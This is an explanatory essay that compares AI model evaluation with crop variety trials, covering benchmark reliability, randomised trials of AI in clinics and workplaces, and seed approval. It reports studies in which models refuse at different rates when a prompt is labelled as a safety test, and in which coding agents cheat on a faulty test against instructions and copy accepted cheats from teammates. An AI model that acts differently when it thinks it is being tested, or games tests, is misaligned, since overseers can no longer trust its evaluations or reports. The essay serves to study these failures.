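A developer might want to average all these results into one score per model. Gringras used a generalisability coefficient to estimate how reliable such a score would be. This coefficient is essentially the heritability of a trial mean, with benchmarks and scaffolds in place of sites and years. It was 0.251 for the five models with complete data. If that figure is right, a model that scores 10 points above the average would be expected to score only about 2.5 points above it on a new set of similar benchmarks and scaffolds. Using 12 benchmarks and 8 scaffolds would raise the coefficient to an estimated 0.51, still well below the 0.8 that Utz and Laidig consider desirable for recommending crop varieties.

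However, the 95 per cent interval for the coefficient runs from 0 to 0.879, because five models give little information about how much models differ in general. The estimate also changes with the analysis, to 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that can include Gemini, and 0 on the data before exclusions. With an interval this wide, a developer has no good grounds for releasing a model based on a single score, although the interval does not show that such a score is worthless. Gringras recommends reporting every combination of benchmark and set-up instead. Testing more models would narrow the interval, and adding benchmarks would make the score more reliable, but adding questions of the same kinds would help little.

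### Question format and scoring

In a separate experiment, Gringras gave five models 220 questions with and without answer options and collected 4,400 answers. Removing the options raised the rate of non-sycophantic answers from 33.7 to 53.3 per cent. Safe answers rose by 4.8 percentage points on BBQ and 5.7 on TruthfulQA, while correct answers on MMLU, the general knowledge test, fell by 9.2.

A program read the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version, but a language model judged the open answers, so it is unclear how much of each gap comes from the tested model's behaviour and how much from the scoring. A judge that was equally lenient on everything would probably have raised the MMLU scores too, and another model checked 30 open BBQ answers and found no undue leniency. However, the judge could still have been too lenient on sycophancy, which has the largest gap. Having people re-score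 the answers without knowing which model wrote them would be a stronger test.

The models' ranking on sycophancy also depended on the format. GPT-5.2 scored 57.1 per cent to Opus's 42.1 with answer options, but 60.0 per cent to Opus's 75.0 without them. This comparison used only 70 sycophancy questions, though, and Opus was ahead in direct use in the main study, which used 500 multiple-choice questions. The choice of questions may explain part of the reversal.

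Scoring faults can change results as much as any scaffold does. In a side test of commercial agent frameworks, a scoring program treated the word "I" in an answer as the choice of option I. Two frameworks differed by 48 points before Gringras corrected the fault and by 15 afterwards. Rewording a judge's instructions can also change a ranking. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) compared four models under five wordings. On a reading test scored for correctness, models changed position in 43.3 per cent of the comparisons between wordings, while on a set of conversation tasks the order never changed. Some apparent model-by-context interaction may therefore come from the scoring, so testers who change the context should keep the scoring the same if they can.

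### Values in five writing tasks

The task a user sets is also part of the context. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between pairs of options while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no stated task. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on questions such as which had the more interesting culture. In the other, they chose among 50 outcomes, such as receiving money, preventing a death in a particular region or stopping their own shutdown. Together, the experiments collected more than 1.2 million choices.

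A model's ranking of the 50 outcomes was much the same in every context, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts. Yet 60.8 per cent of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. The correlation can stay high despite these changes because the outcomes range from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, so swaps between similar outcomes hardly affect it. Among outcomes concerning human life, the correlation between the two least similar contexts averaged only 0.71. The swaps can still be serious, as when Claude Sonnet 4.6, writing a school essay, ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts.

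Trhlik and colleagues also calculated how many units of one outcome a model would trade for another. For the median pair, the highest rate across the five contexts was 2.47 times the lowest. Chance accounts for some of this gap, since the highest of five noisy estimates would exceed the lowest even if context had no effect. But the country experiment also compared changes of context with ordinary rewording. For one Llama model, changing the writing task significantly altered the country preferences in 22 of 60 comparisons, while paraphrasing the question did so in 3 of 30.

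These are rankings of outcomes by a model, so they are little evidence of whether the models themselves would change places. A smaller exploratory study in the same paper comes closer to a variety trial. Nine models each wrote 2,500 texts, and Trhlik and colleagues ranked the models on emotions and personality traits in each context. Agreement between the rankings averaged 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the median difference between models was only 0.3 percentage points, so small changes could easily reorder them.

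The main experiments used only English prompts and a narrow range of writing tasks. They also cannot distinguish a change in a model's preferences from a change in its estimate of what the user wants. That distinction may matter little to an operator who has to deal with the resulting choices.

### Accuracy and safety in radiology

Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions under each of six conditions, for a total of 40,800 evaluations. A radiologist had marked in advance which wrong options could harm a patient. In this study, a high-risk error is a wrong answer that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. Dangerous overconfidence is a wrong and clinically risky answer that the model gives consistently when asked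 repeatedly.

| Material supplied with the question | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clinicians' notes supporting the right answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| The same notes with a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Results of one search of a radiology website | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Report from a multi-step search of the same website | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
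| As much retrieved text as the model can take | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

A hospital that looked only at accuracy would prefer the multi-step search to the single one, even though the multi-step search led to dangerous overconfidence more often and to slightly more high-risk errors. But it also reduced answers that contradicted the clinicians' notes from 11.7 to 9.0 per cent, and directly unsafe answers from 1.9 to 1.6 per cent. Whether safety improved along with accuracy therefore depends on which safety measure the hospital cares about most. When given the clinicians' notes, all 34 models became more accurate and made fewer high-risk errors.

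The differences between the two searches depend on only a few questions. A change of 0.7 percentage points in high-risk errors equals 1.4 questions out of 200, and testing 34 models does not make up for the small number of questions, because all the models answered the same ones. High-risk errors were also concentrated in certain questions. On each of the 15 riskiest, more than half of the models made a high-risk error when they had no added material.

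According to Wind and colleagues, the condition accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in accuracy and 45 per cent of the variation in high-risk errors, while the model's family accounted for 9 and 8 per cent. Most of this difference comes from the two conditions with clinicians' notes. People who knew the right answers wrote the notes, and Wind and colleagues treat them as an upper limit that no hospital could reach in practice. Without those two conditions, the variance between the condition averages falls by roughly 95 per cent for both measures.

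A condition that helps every model doesn't change which one a hospital should buy. The interaction between model family and condition accounted for only 6 per cent of the variation in accuracy and 4 per cent in high-risk errors. The study is therefore stronger evidence for improving the material given to a model than for choosing different models in different conditions. It covered only written multiple-choice questions, while radiologists work with images and write free-text reports.

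### Whether every configuration needs its own test

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue for collecting evidence from each configuration of a system. A system's behaviour depends on the model, the scaffold and the context, so testing the model alone cannot determine how the system will behave unless the other two are fixed or make no difference. The logic is sound, but it also applies to wheat, whose yield depends on both the variety and the field. Breeders can still recommend varieties for untested farms when the interaction between variety and field is small enough. The argument does not establish how large the corresponding interaction is for AI.

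In a preliminary experiment, researchers gave 15 prompts on medical, legal and technical matters to Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout under four sets of instructions, producing 180 transcripts. Two coders who did not know which instructions had been used scored each response from 0 to 2 for how well it helped the user check the answer. Instructions to state uncertainties and assumptions raised Claude's average from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 under all four sets. Llama's scores changed little and were highest with no special instructions.

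The effect on Claude is too large to be due to chance. But with only 12 main transcripts for each model and set of instructions, the experiment cannot show that GPT-4o never responds. The instructions also asked for the behaviour that the coders scored, so the experiment may have measured instruction-following more than anything specific to alignment. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge the objection that testing every deployment separately would make systems hard to compare. They propose that all testers use a fixed set of scaffolds, much as breeders use common trial sites.

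Other studies suggest that rankings are fairly stable, at least when only the wording changes. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (2026) reworded benchmark questions for 23 models. Replacing words with synonyms significantly lowered the MMLU scores of 22 models but barely changed the ranking. The correlation between the original and new rankings was 0.98, which corresponds to two or three of the 253 possible pairs of models changing order. The ranking changed more on a reading test, where some models moved four or five places.

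Much of the change in rankings occurs among models with nearly equal scores. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, changing the prompt moved some of the 15 models by up to seven places in the overall ranking. Scores in the middle were so close that a change of 0.01 to 0.02 could move a model several places, while the top and bottom groups stayed apart. *GYROval* (2026) had a similar result for 20 models in a test of cultural values. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every decision role, while some models in the middle moved 9 to 14 places.

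*Brittlebench* (2026) seems to contradict this, since a single change to the prompt altered the ranking of six open models in 63 per cent of cases. But that figure counts any reordering, even a swap between two neighbours, which leaves a correlation of 0.94 between the old and new rankings. Padding the prompt with quotation marks and blank lines had a larger effect, reducing the average correlation to between 0.63 and 0.67 when the prompt contained no worked examples.

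Rankings can also be highly correlated without having the same winner. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) ranked prompts instead of models, and the usual winner often failed to come first even when the rankings agreed fairly well.

A published ranking is therefore good enough for drawing up a shortlist. A buyer who cuts twenty models to five loses little if two models near the middle are in the wrong order. The ranking is much less useful for choosing between the last two candidates, and it cannot show whether a system meets an absolute standard. For example, a hospital that accepts at most 3 per cent high-risk errors would have to test its own set-up, because the averages in the radiology study ranged from 2.6 to 12.0 per cent depending on the material supplied.

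An operator with one or two configurations can test them all, but a developer usually can't. Five models, four scaffolds, ten prompts and five languages make 1,000 combinations. The sycophancy results suggest a way to run fewer tests, though this is an inference from a single experiment. The ranking stayed the same under the scaffolds that kept the question whole but changed under the one that removed part of it. Developers could therefore prioritise set-ups that change what information reaches the model, and test fewer that only change the wording.

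### Models that respond to signs of a test

Wheat cannot recognise a trial, whereas a language model may behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. This gives crop trials a further advantage, unrelated to their design. Farmers do know which plots are in a trial, however, and Kenyan farmers took better care of their trial plots than of their other fields.

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, used paired prompts to test whether models respond differently to the same task in different contexts. They worded each of 20 tasks, most of them sensitive or harmful requests, in two ways. A short introduction presented the task as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a user in a live interaction, or as a standalone request. Each model answered every version seven times, giving 840 answers per model, and a language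 model that could not see the introduction classified them.

OLMo-3-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, refused 59.3 per cent of the time under the evaluation label, 55.0 per cent under the live label and 47.5 per cent with neither. Only the difference between the evaluation label and no label was statistically significant. The model also gave harmful help 3.6 per cent of the time under the evaluation label, compared with 7.1 per cent under the live one. Four other models, from Mistral, Microsoft and Meta, refused 7 to 20 percentage points less often under the evaluation label than under the live one. A test with the evaluation label would therefore make OLMo look safer than it is in use, and the other four look less cautious than they are.

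When Burnat and Davidson had a second judge model re-score the answers, OLMo's pattern remained, but most of its differences from the other models were no longer significant. The first judge assessed whether an answer helped with a harmful task, and the second assessed whether the text contained unsafe material. The evaluation label also mentioned safety, so the models may have responded to that word rather than to the idea of a test. This pilot used 20 tasks, and the planned full study has 480.

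Burnat and Davidson measured a change in behaviour and draw no conclusion about intent. A model might refuse more under an evaluation label simply because its training included many refusals of test-like prompts, but Burnat and Davidson did not check the training data.

A tester can estimate without bias the effect of labelling prompts as tests or live use by assigning the labels at random, as Fisher assigned crop varieties to plots. But randomisation cannot solve the problem that the prompts labelled as live are also part of an experiment. The model may respond to other signs of the experiment, so the difference in its behaviour between the two labels may not equal the difference between testing and real use.

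An ordinary benchmark doesn't compare a model's behavior across contexts, because every question comes from the same test. Comparisons between models remain fair if signs of testing shift all of them equally, but the ranking is biased if those signs make one model more cautious and another less so. In that case, more questions or reruns only narrow the confidence interval around the wrong value.

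To detect such a bias, testers need observations from outside the test, such as refusals measured the same way in ordinary use or in tests with real users. But a mismatch would not prove that the model had responded to signs of a test, because the users and their requests would probably differ too.

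## Randomised trials of AI in clinics and workplaces

Randomised trials in clinics and workplaces compare clinicians, programmers and office staff who use an AI system for their own work with similar colleagues who work without it. The group without AI shows what would have happened otherwise, so these trials can measure how much difference the system makes, while benchmarks measure what a model can do.

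Most randomised trials of AI in clinics and workplaces compare AI with no AI, rather than one model with another. If we infer a parallel with crop trials, the AI system is the new variety and the usual way of working is the check. A crossover interaction would mean that the AI system helps at one site and does harm at another.

### Fifteen clinics in Nairobi

Penda Health runs low-cost clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, where most patients see a clinical officer, a practitioner with three years of training and a one-year internship. In January 2025, Penda gave about half of these clinicians a tool called AI Consult. It sends the patient's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points in a visit and returns a green, yellow or red signal. Clinicians must acknowledge a red signal but may then ignore it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes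 the trial, which covered nearly 40,000 visits. OpenAI funded the trial and took part in the analysis.

Penda randomised clinicians within each of 15 clinics, so each clinic served as a block. The groups were still not perfectly balanced. Some clinicians left before the trial began, so 57 had the AI tool and 49 did not. Clinics in one part of the city also supplied 43 per cent of the AI group's visits but 34 per cent of the other group's.

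For the comparison group, AI Consult ran in shadow mode, assessing every visit without showing the clinician its signals. This let the researchers count how often visits in each group ended with an unresolved red alert. At first the share was 35 to 40 per cent in both groups, so clinicians who saw the alerts seldom acted on them. By the end it was 20 per cent in the group that saw the alerts and 40 per cent in the comparison group. Crop field trials have no equivalent to shadow mode, because researchers cannot tell from a plot of the old variety how the new one would have grown there.

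To measure errors, 108 physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group each clinician was in. The table gives the relative reduction in errors in the AI group.

| Type of error | First month | Main period | 95% interval, main period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 17% | 32% | 22 to 41% |
| Ordering tests | 14% | 10% | 1 to 19% |
| Diagnosis | 6% | 16% | 7 to 24% |
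| Treatment | 4% | 13% | 7 to 18% |

In absolute terms, the main-period drop was from about 35 to 29 per cent of visits for diagnostic errors, and from about 57 to 49 per cent for treatment errors.

During the first month, Penda rewrote the prompts so that AI Consult stopped asking for tests the clinics could not do, adjusted the threshold for alerts, and fixed delays that had made some alerts arrive too late. Penda then began coaching the clinicians in the AI group and telling them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. This is like changing both the seed and the fertiliser partway through a crop trial. Korom and colleagues analyse the two periods separately, but they cannot tell how much of the later gain came from the software, the coaching or practice. The intervals for the two periods also overlap, so chance may explain part of the difference. A clinic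 that installed the software without the coaching might get results closer to those of the first month.

The raters saw only the written notes, and clinicians with the tool wrote longer notes (about 600 characters by the end, compared with 490 for those without it). Some of the apparent improvement in care, especially in history-taking, may therefore reflect better record-keeping. Two physicians who rated the same visit also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, although such random disagreement is more likely to hide a difference between groups than to create one.

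Eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group and 4.3 per cent in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda had answers from only about 39 per cent of patients. Patients' reports may also be a poor measure of care, because those who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9 against 12.3 per cent), perhaps because they got the medicine they wanted.

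### Differences between the clinics

Because Penda randomised within clinics, researchers could in principle estimate the tool's effect in each one. The statistical model of Korom and colleagues allows each clinic its own error rate, and these rates varied a good deal, much as fields differ in fertility. But the model has no term for an interaction between clinic and tool, so it does not show whether AI Consult helped more in some clinics than in others. Separate estimates would be very rough anyway, because each clinic had about seven clinicians, split between two groups.

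In a second trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested the same tool at 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. The main analysis included 103 clinicians and 9,347 patients. Experts judged that treatment had failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the control group. But after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with AI, with a 95 per cent interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher.

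The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the two groups of patients were spread so unevenly across clinics. At one clinic, 90 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 585 saw one without. At another, the numbers were 329 and 24. Randomising clinicians within each clinic balances the patient groups only if the clinicians see similar numbers of patients, so the analysis had to account for clinic, as the design did.

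The estimated effect favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics, but each clinic had only about 12 treatment failures on average. Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the effect's standard deviation between clinics was 0.22 in log odds, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.67. If the effects are normally distributed, the central estimate implies that the tool increases failures at about one clinic in ten, but the interval allows anything from a nearly uniform benefit to increased failures at about one clinic in three.

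More patients would help, but a co-author on the second trial estimates that detecting a difference in outcomes like these would take about 139,000 people (Michigan Public, 2026). Detecting differences between clinics would take even more. All the clinics also belong to one company, with one records system and, as Korom and colleagues acknowledge, unusually good technical support. Adding more Penda clinics would therefore be a little like adding fields on one well-run farm.

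### A hundred thousand women

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on 105,934 women in Sweden who had breast screening in 2021 and 2022. Researchers randomly assigned each woman to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the other, an AI system assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and helped them find suspicious areas.

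Screening detected 80.5 per cent of cancers with AI and 73.8 per cent without. Both procedures gave the all-clear to 98.5 per cent of women without cancer. Detecting more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some would never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted cancers that appeared between screenings, which occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial ruled out an increase of more than 20 per cent with AI, the limit the researchers had set in advance.

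The trial tested one AI product, Transpara, at four screening sites. It included enough women to cover differences in age and breast density well (tumours are harder to see in dense tissue), and Gommers and colleagues found that the gain in detection was consistent across both. But the women shared a few sites' equipment, radiologists and screening routines. If radiologists elsewhere already miss fewer cancers, or their machines produce different images, testing another 100,000 women at the same four sites would not measure how much the gain changes. Extra participants are like extra plots in the heritability formula, which reduce only the last term.

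The comparison also depends on fewer women than the trial's size suggests, because only those with cancer count towards the detection rate. The published rates imply about 420 such women in the AI group and 355 in the other. The result is a strong reason to use this product in similar Swedish programmes. A hospital with different equipment or a different screening routine also has good reason to expect a benefit, but should measure it in a smaller trial of its own.

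### Programmers and office staff at several firms

Trials of AI coding help have covered more employers. In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed three trials of an early version of GitHub Copilot, which suggests code as a programmer types. As a rough measure of finished work, they counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program.

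| Firm | Period | Developers | Change in pull requests | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | September 2022 to April 2023 | 1,746 | +27% | 13 |
| Accenture | July to December 2023 | 320 | +18% | 19 |
| An electronics manufacturer | September to October 2023 | 3,054 | +54% | 43 |
| All three combined | | | +26% | 10 |

These figures estimate the effect on developers who took up the tool because their employer offered it. Many developers did not accept the offer, and at Microsoft only 8.5 per cent of those invited signed up in the first two weeks.

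Cui and colleagues write that the estimates vary significantly between experiments, but chance could easily explain the variation in the estimates for pull requests. If Copilot had the same effect at all three firms, standard errors this large would produce a spread at least as wide about three times in four. A fourth trial, which Accenture abandoned after laying off 42 per cent of the participants, adds little evidence either way because its estimate of −39 per cent had a standard error of 37.

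Copilot's effect on how often developers compiled their code probably did differ between companies. It increased compilations by 92 per cent at Accenture and 23 per cent at Microsoft, a gap that chance would seldom produce. The share of successful compilations fell by 17 per cent at Accenture and hardly changed at Microsoft. As with yield and moisture in the maize trials, a tool's effect may be similar across sites on one measure but not on another. It is impossible to say what caused the difference, because the Accenture trial began three months after the Microsoft one had ended, and Accenture offered training while Microsoft sent only emails. At Microsoft, less experienced developers were more likely to adopt Copilot and seemed to gain more from it.

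Randomised trials elsewhere have also produced conflicting results. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, cite some that found no significant change in pull requests and one that found a significant rise. The studies are hard to combine because they use different measures. The review *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026) finds that developers perceive benefits more often than objective measurements show them, and concludes that the evidence does not support simple, universal claims.

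The closest workplace equivalent of a multi-site crop trial is a study of Microsoft's M365 Copilot, an assistant for email, documents and meetings. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covered more than 6,000 people at 56 firms, each of which assigned scarce licences at random among suitable employees. A licence reduced the time people spent reading email by 12 minutes a week, or 7 per cent, and the time they took to complete a Word document by about 6 per cent.

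Average weekly use among licence holders ranged from 9 per cent at one firm to 75 per cent at another, so the same offer amounted to very different treatments. On average, licences had almost no effect on meeting time, but as many firms had significant decreases as significant increases. This looks like a crossover, where the effect changes direction between firms. That is plausible, because a firm can use better meeting summaries either to hold fewer meetings or to move more work into them. However, testing 56 firms at the usual 5 per cent level would produce about three significant results by chance, split between the two directions. The pattern is convincing only if well over three firms had significant changes.

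Microsoft invited only very large firms, so they were not a random sample either. Most of them kept their highest-priority employees out of the study because half the participants would receive no licence.

### The same programmers a year later

In early 2025, researchers at METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI, asked 16 programmers to list tasks from software projects they knew well, then randomly decided whether to allow AI for each of the 246 tasks (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The unit of the trial was the task, and each programmer served as a block, with tasks in both groups. Tasks took 19 per cent longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent. The programmers believed that AI had saved them about 20 per cent of their time, so a survey without a comparison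 group would have wrongly suggested that AI made them faster.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. According to METR (2026), tasks in this trial took the original programmers 18 per cent less time with AI (interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and the new ones 4 per cent less (interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more). The two groups did not clearly differ. The intervals for the original programmers in the two trials barely overlap, so the change between periods is probably not due to chance alone.

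METR nevertheless considers the new figures unreliable. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and between 30 and 50 per cent of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One participant completed none of the tasks assigned by lottery to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from 150 to 50 dollars an hour, which probably made the problem worse. Some participants worked on something else while an AI agent finished a task, so it was unclear how much time the task had taken. METR thinks that AI would have helped most with the missing people and tasks, and that the true saving is therefore probably larger than the estimates.

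Crop trials do not face this problem in the same form, because breeders decide which variety each plot gets. As AI becomes part of ordinary work, comparing it with no AI gets harder and is less useful to employers who have already adopted it. Trials could instead compare a new system with the one people already use, as breeders compare a new variety with a check variety. Programmers would have less reason to refuse, and buyers would learn how the new system compares with their current one. METR's plans include shorter, more intensive experiments with higher pay, and assigning each programmer to work either with or without AI throughout. It expects the second change to reduce selection bias in the tasks but worsen it in the participants.

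### Three tests of one application

NIST's ARIA programme shows how much a result can depend on the kind of test, although it has no comparison group. NIST (2025) reports on a pilot with three applications, one for planning trips, one for discussing television series without spoilers, and one for planning meals. In model testing, the applications answered a fixed set of prompts. In red teaming, people tried to make them break their rules. In field testing, people used them much as they might at home. NIST combined the ratings into a score from 0 to 10, with higher scores meaning more risk.

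| Application | Model testing | Red teaming | Field testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trip planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| Television guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each application had a different task, so scores can be compared only within a row. Fixed prompts gave the lowest score for two applications and the highest for the third. Model testing therefore had no consistent bias that a developer could correct for.

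This was a small pilot, with 508 annotated conversations and seven annotators. The meal planner's 6.30 in model testing came from only eight fixed prompts, all about hamburgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. One asked for them "the more raw, the better", and another was on behalf of someone with coeliac disease. Field testers instead asked about meals they might want to cook. Model testing also used only the annotators' judgements, whereas the field score of 2.80 is an average of 3.56 from the annotators and 2.03 from the testers. Comparing only the annotators' scores narrows the gap, but it remains large.

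### Plots that affect their neighbours

A randomised comparison normally assumes that one unit's result does not depend on what its neighbours receive. In a field it often does, which statisticians call interference. Tall varieties shade their neighbours, and a variety prone to rust spreads spores to a more resistant one, which then looks worse than it would in a field of its own.

Colleagues in a clinic can also affect one another's results. One of Penda's clinicians said that better notes from those with AI Consult had a "ripple effect" on those without it. If the comparison group picks up good habits this way, the trial understates the tool's benefit. The shadow-mode data provide a check on this. The share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45 to 35 per cent among clinicians who could see the alerts, which suggests that they were learning from them. Among the others it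 stayed between 45 and 50 per cent, so any spread between colleagues was apparently too small to change this measure.

Workload could have biased the first trial in the opposite direction. Clinicians with the tool spent a median of 16 minutes on a visit, compared with 13 minutes for those without it, and typically handled slightly fewer visits. If the clinicians without the tool had to see the remaining patients, they may have made more mistakes than they would have in a clinic without AI.

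In offices, interference between workers limits what a trial can forecast. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe, Immorlica and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a later version of the M365 Copilot study, with 66 firms, the median worker had only one close colleague with access. The study can estimate what happens when one person gets the assistant, but a firm that buys it for everyone may see quite different effects on shared work such as meetings. Use of a tool also tends to cluster. At Microsoft in early 2026, Murphy-Hill and colleagues found that engineers had about three times the odds of trying a coding agent if more than a quarter of the people under the same senior manager already used it. The comparison was not randomised, so part of the association may arise because people in the same group do similar work.

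AI agents that can see each other's work may interfere much more strongly. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one test was wrong, so agents could pass it only by cheating. The instructions forbade cheating and told agents to report a task they could not complete. Across 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid varied what agents could see of their teammates' work. When working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams, 94 per cent cheated after seeing a cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4 per cent of those who had seen only honest work. Most agents copied the cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected.

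Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each network had one planted cheater, and every agent saw the work of six neighbours. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On one problem, without warnings from honest agents, cheating rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. On a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated, so the strength of the interference depends heavily on the task.

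The ranking of some models seemed to reverse when agents could see an accepted cheat. With no accepted cheat in the team's record, 9 per cent of GPT-4.1 agents and 17 per cent of GPT-5.6 Terra agents cheated. With one accepted cheat, the figures were 86 and 58 per cent. There were 78 agents in each condition, so the second gap is far too large to be due to chance, but the first could be. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid concludes that tests of advanced models should let agents see the graded work of others. A buyer who tested each model alone might pick one that behaves badly in a team.

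Agronomists reduce interference between plots by sowing buffer rows of a plot's own variety along its edges and harvesting only the middle, where the neighbouring plot has less influence. The two Penda trials similarly left out patients who had seen clinicians from both groups. Unlike discarding edge rows, this could bias the results, because these patients may differ from the rest, for example by being ill enough to stay through a change of shift.

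For AI agents, a break in memory can act as a buffer. In Vaid's experiments, agents finished one problem and then started another with an empty team record. Within the same conversation, 70 per cent of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Testers who reuse agents should therefore start each trial task in a new conversation, unless they want to measure carry-over.

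The other remedy is to randomise whole groups. At Microsoft, Cui and colleagues report, 1,130 of the developers received or did not receive Copilot as complete teams, with an average of 6.2 members. This keeps most of the interference inside the groups, and it comes closer to how a firm would use the tool. The cost is precision, because people in one team tend to have similar results. The variance of the comparison rises by a factor of about

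1 + (m − 1) × c

where m is the size of the team and c is the correlation between members' results. With 6.2 members and a correlation of 0.2, chosen for illustration, the factor is about 2, so 1,130 developers provide roughly as much information as 550 randomised one by one.

Randomising larger groups makes the trade-off harsher. If Penda had randomised whole clinics, clinicians with and without the tool would no longer have worked side by side, but there would have been only 15 units, and differences between clinics would have affected the comparison instead of cancelling out. Vaid's experiment had the same problem. Cheating reached 34 per cent of agents in networks with random links and 26 per cent in tightly clustered ones, but with only 12 networks the experiment had little power to tell whether the layout mattered. Vaid would have needed more networks, because adding agents to each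 one would not have helped much.

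## How seed is approved, watched and withdrawn

After a trial produces an estimate, somebody still has to decide whether to sell the new product. Each firm in the workplace trials made that decision itself. For the main farm crops, many governments have set in advance who decides, how many years of testing are required and what the new variety has to beat.

A new wheat in Europe usually goes through five stages. The breeder first narrows thousands of candidates to a few. Officials then test whether a surviving candidate is a distinct variety and whether it is worth growing. If it passes, the government adds it to a national list, which allows the breeder to sell it. An advisory body may later put it on a much shorter recommended list, which helps farmers choose seed. Meanwhile, seed growers multiply the stock over several harvests.

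The need to grow enough seed slows every release, however good the trial results. If a hectare takes 200 kilograms of seed and yields 8 tonnes, each harvest can sow 40 times the area of the last, so ten hectares become 400 after one harvest and 16,000 after two. A developer can give a new AI model to every user in a day, so any similar delay would have to be deliberate.

### Identity and value

British breeders apply online and send in seed for two sets of tests. *National lists of agricultural and vegetable crops* (2022) explains that the two sets run at the same time and that vegetables need only the identity tests.

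*The Seeds (National Lists of Varieties) Regulations 2001* set three conditions for a variety's identity. A variety is distinct if at least one important characteristic clearly separates it from every other known variety. It is uniform if its plants are alike with very few exceptions, and stable if it still matches its description after repeated propagation. Testing for these conditions takes two years for most species, according to *DUS protocols for testing plant varieties*, guidance from Britain's Animal and Plant Health Agency. The tests give farmers some assurance that a name will refer to the same plant next year. AI buyers often lack this assurance, as the GPT-4o update showed.

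The other tests measure "value for cultivation and use", and normally last at least two years. *Great Britain and Northern Ireland Variety List Trials* (2026) gives the plan for winter wheat for the 2027 harvest:

| Feature | Winter wheat trials |
|---|---|
| Sites | 15 in England and 2 in Scotland |
| Check varieties | Two for animal feed, two for bread, one for biscuits |
| Disease control | Fungicide at all 17 sites, with extra unsprayed plots at 6 |
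| Compulsory measurements | Include yield, lodging (stems falling over), resistance to several diseases, and grain density |

Each trial has at least two plots of every variety. If the variance components were those of German cereals, two years of such trials would give a heritability of about 0.77.

Not all the people who run the trials are independent. The British Society of Plant Breeders, a trade body, organises them, and companies that breed wheat run 7 of the 17 winter wheat sites. Other organisations provide the checks. Statisticians at a separate institute design the layouts, and inspectors visit every trial at least once. Officials also audit 10 per cent of the trials of major species each year, according to *Procedures for DUS and VCU official supervision trials audit*.

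APHA's *VCU trials* (2024) limits the freedom to drop inconvenient results. If more than half of a plot is lost, its yield does not count. If only one plot of a variety survives at a site, analysts normally treat that variety's yield there as missing. They must also query any plot whose yield is more than 2.8 standard deviations from their model's prediction.

Inspectors have more discretion over whole sites. They review any site whose results agree poorly with the others, and consult the trial's operator before deciding whether to exclude it. This can catch a sowing error. But varieties may also rank differently at a site because they really do respond differently to its conditions, and excluding the site would then make the average look more reliable than it is.

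### What counts as a pass

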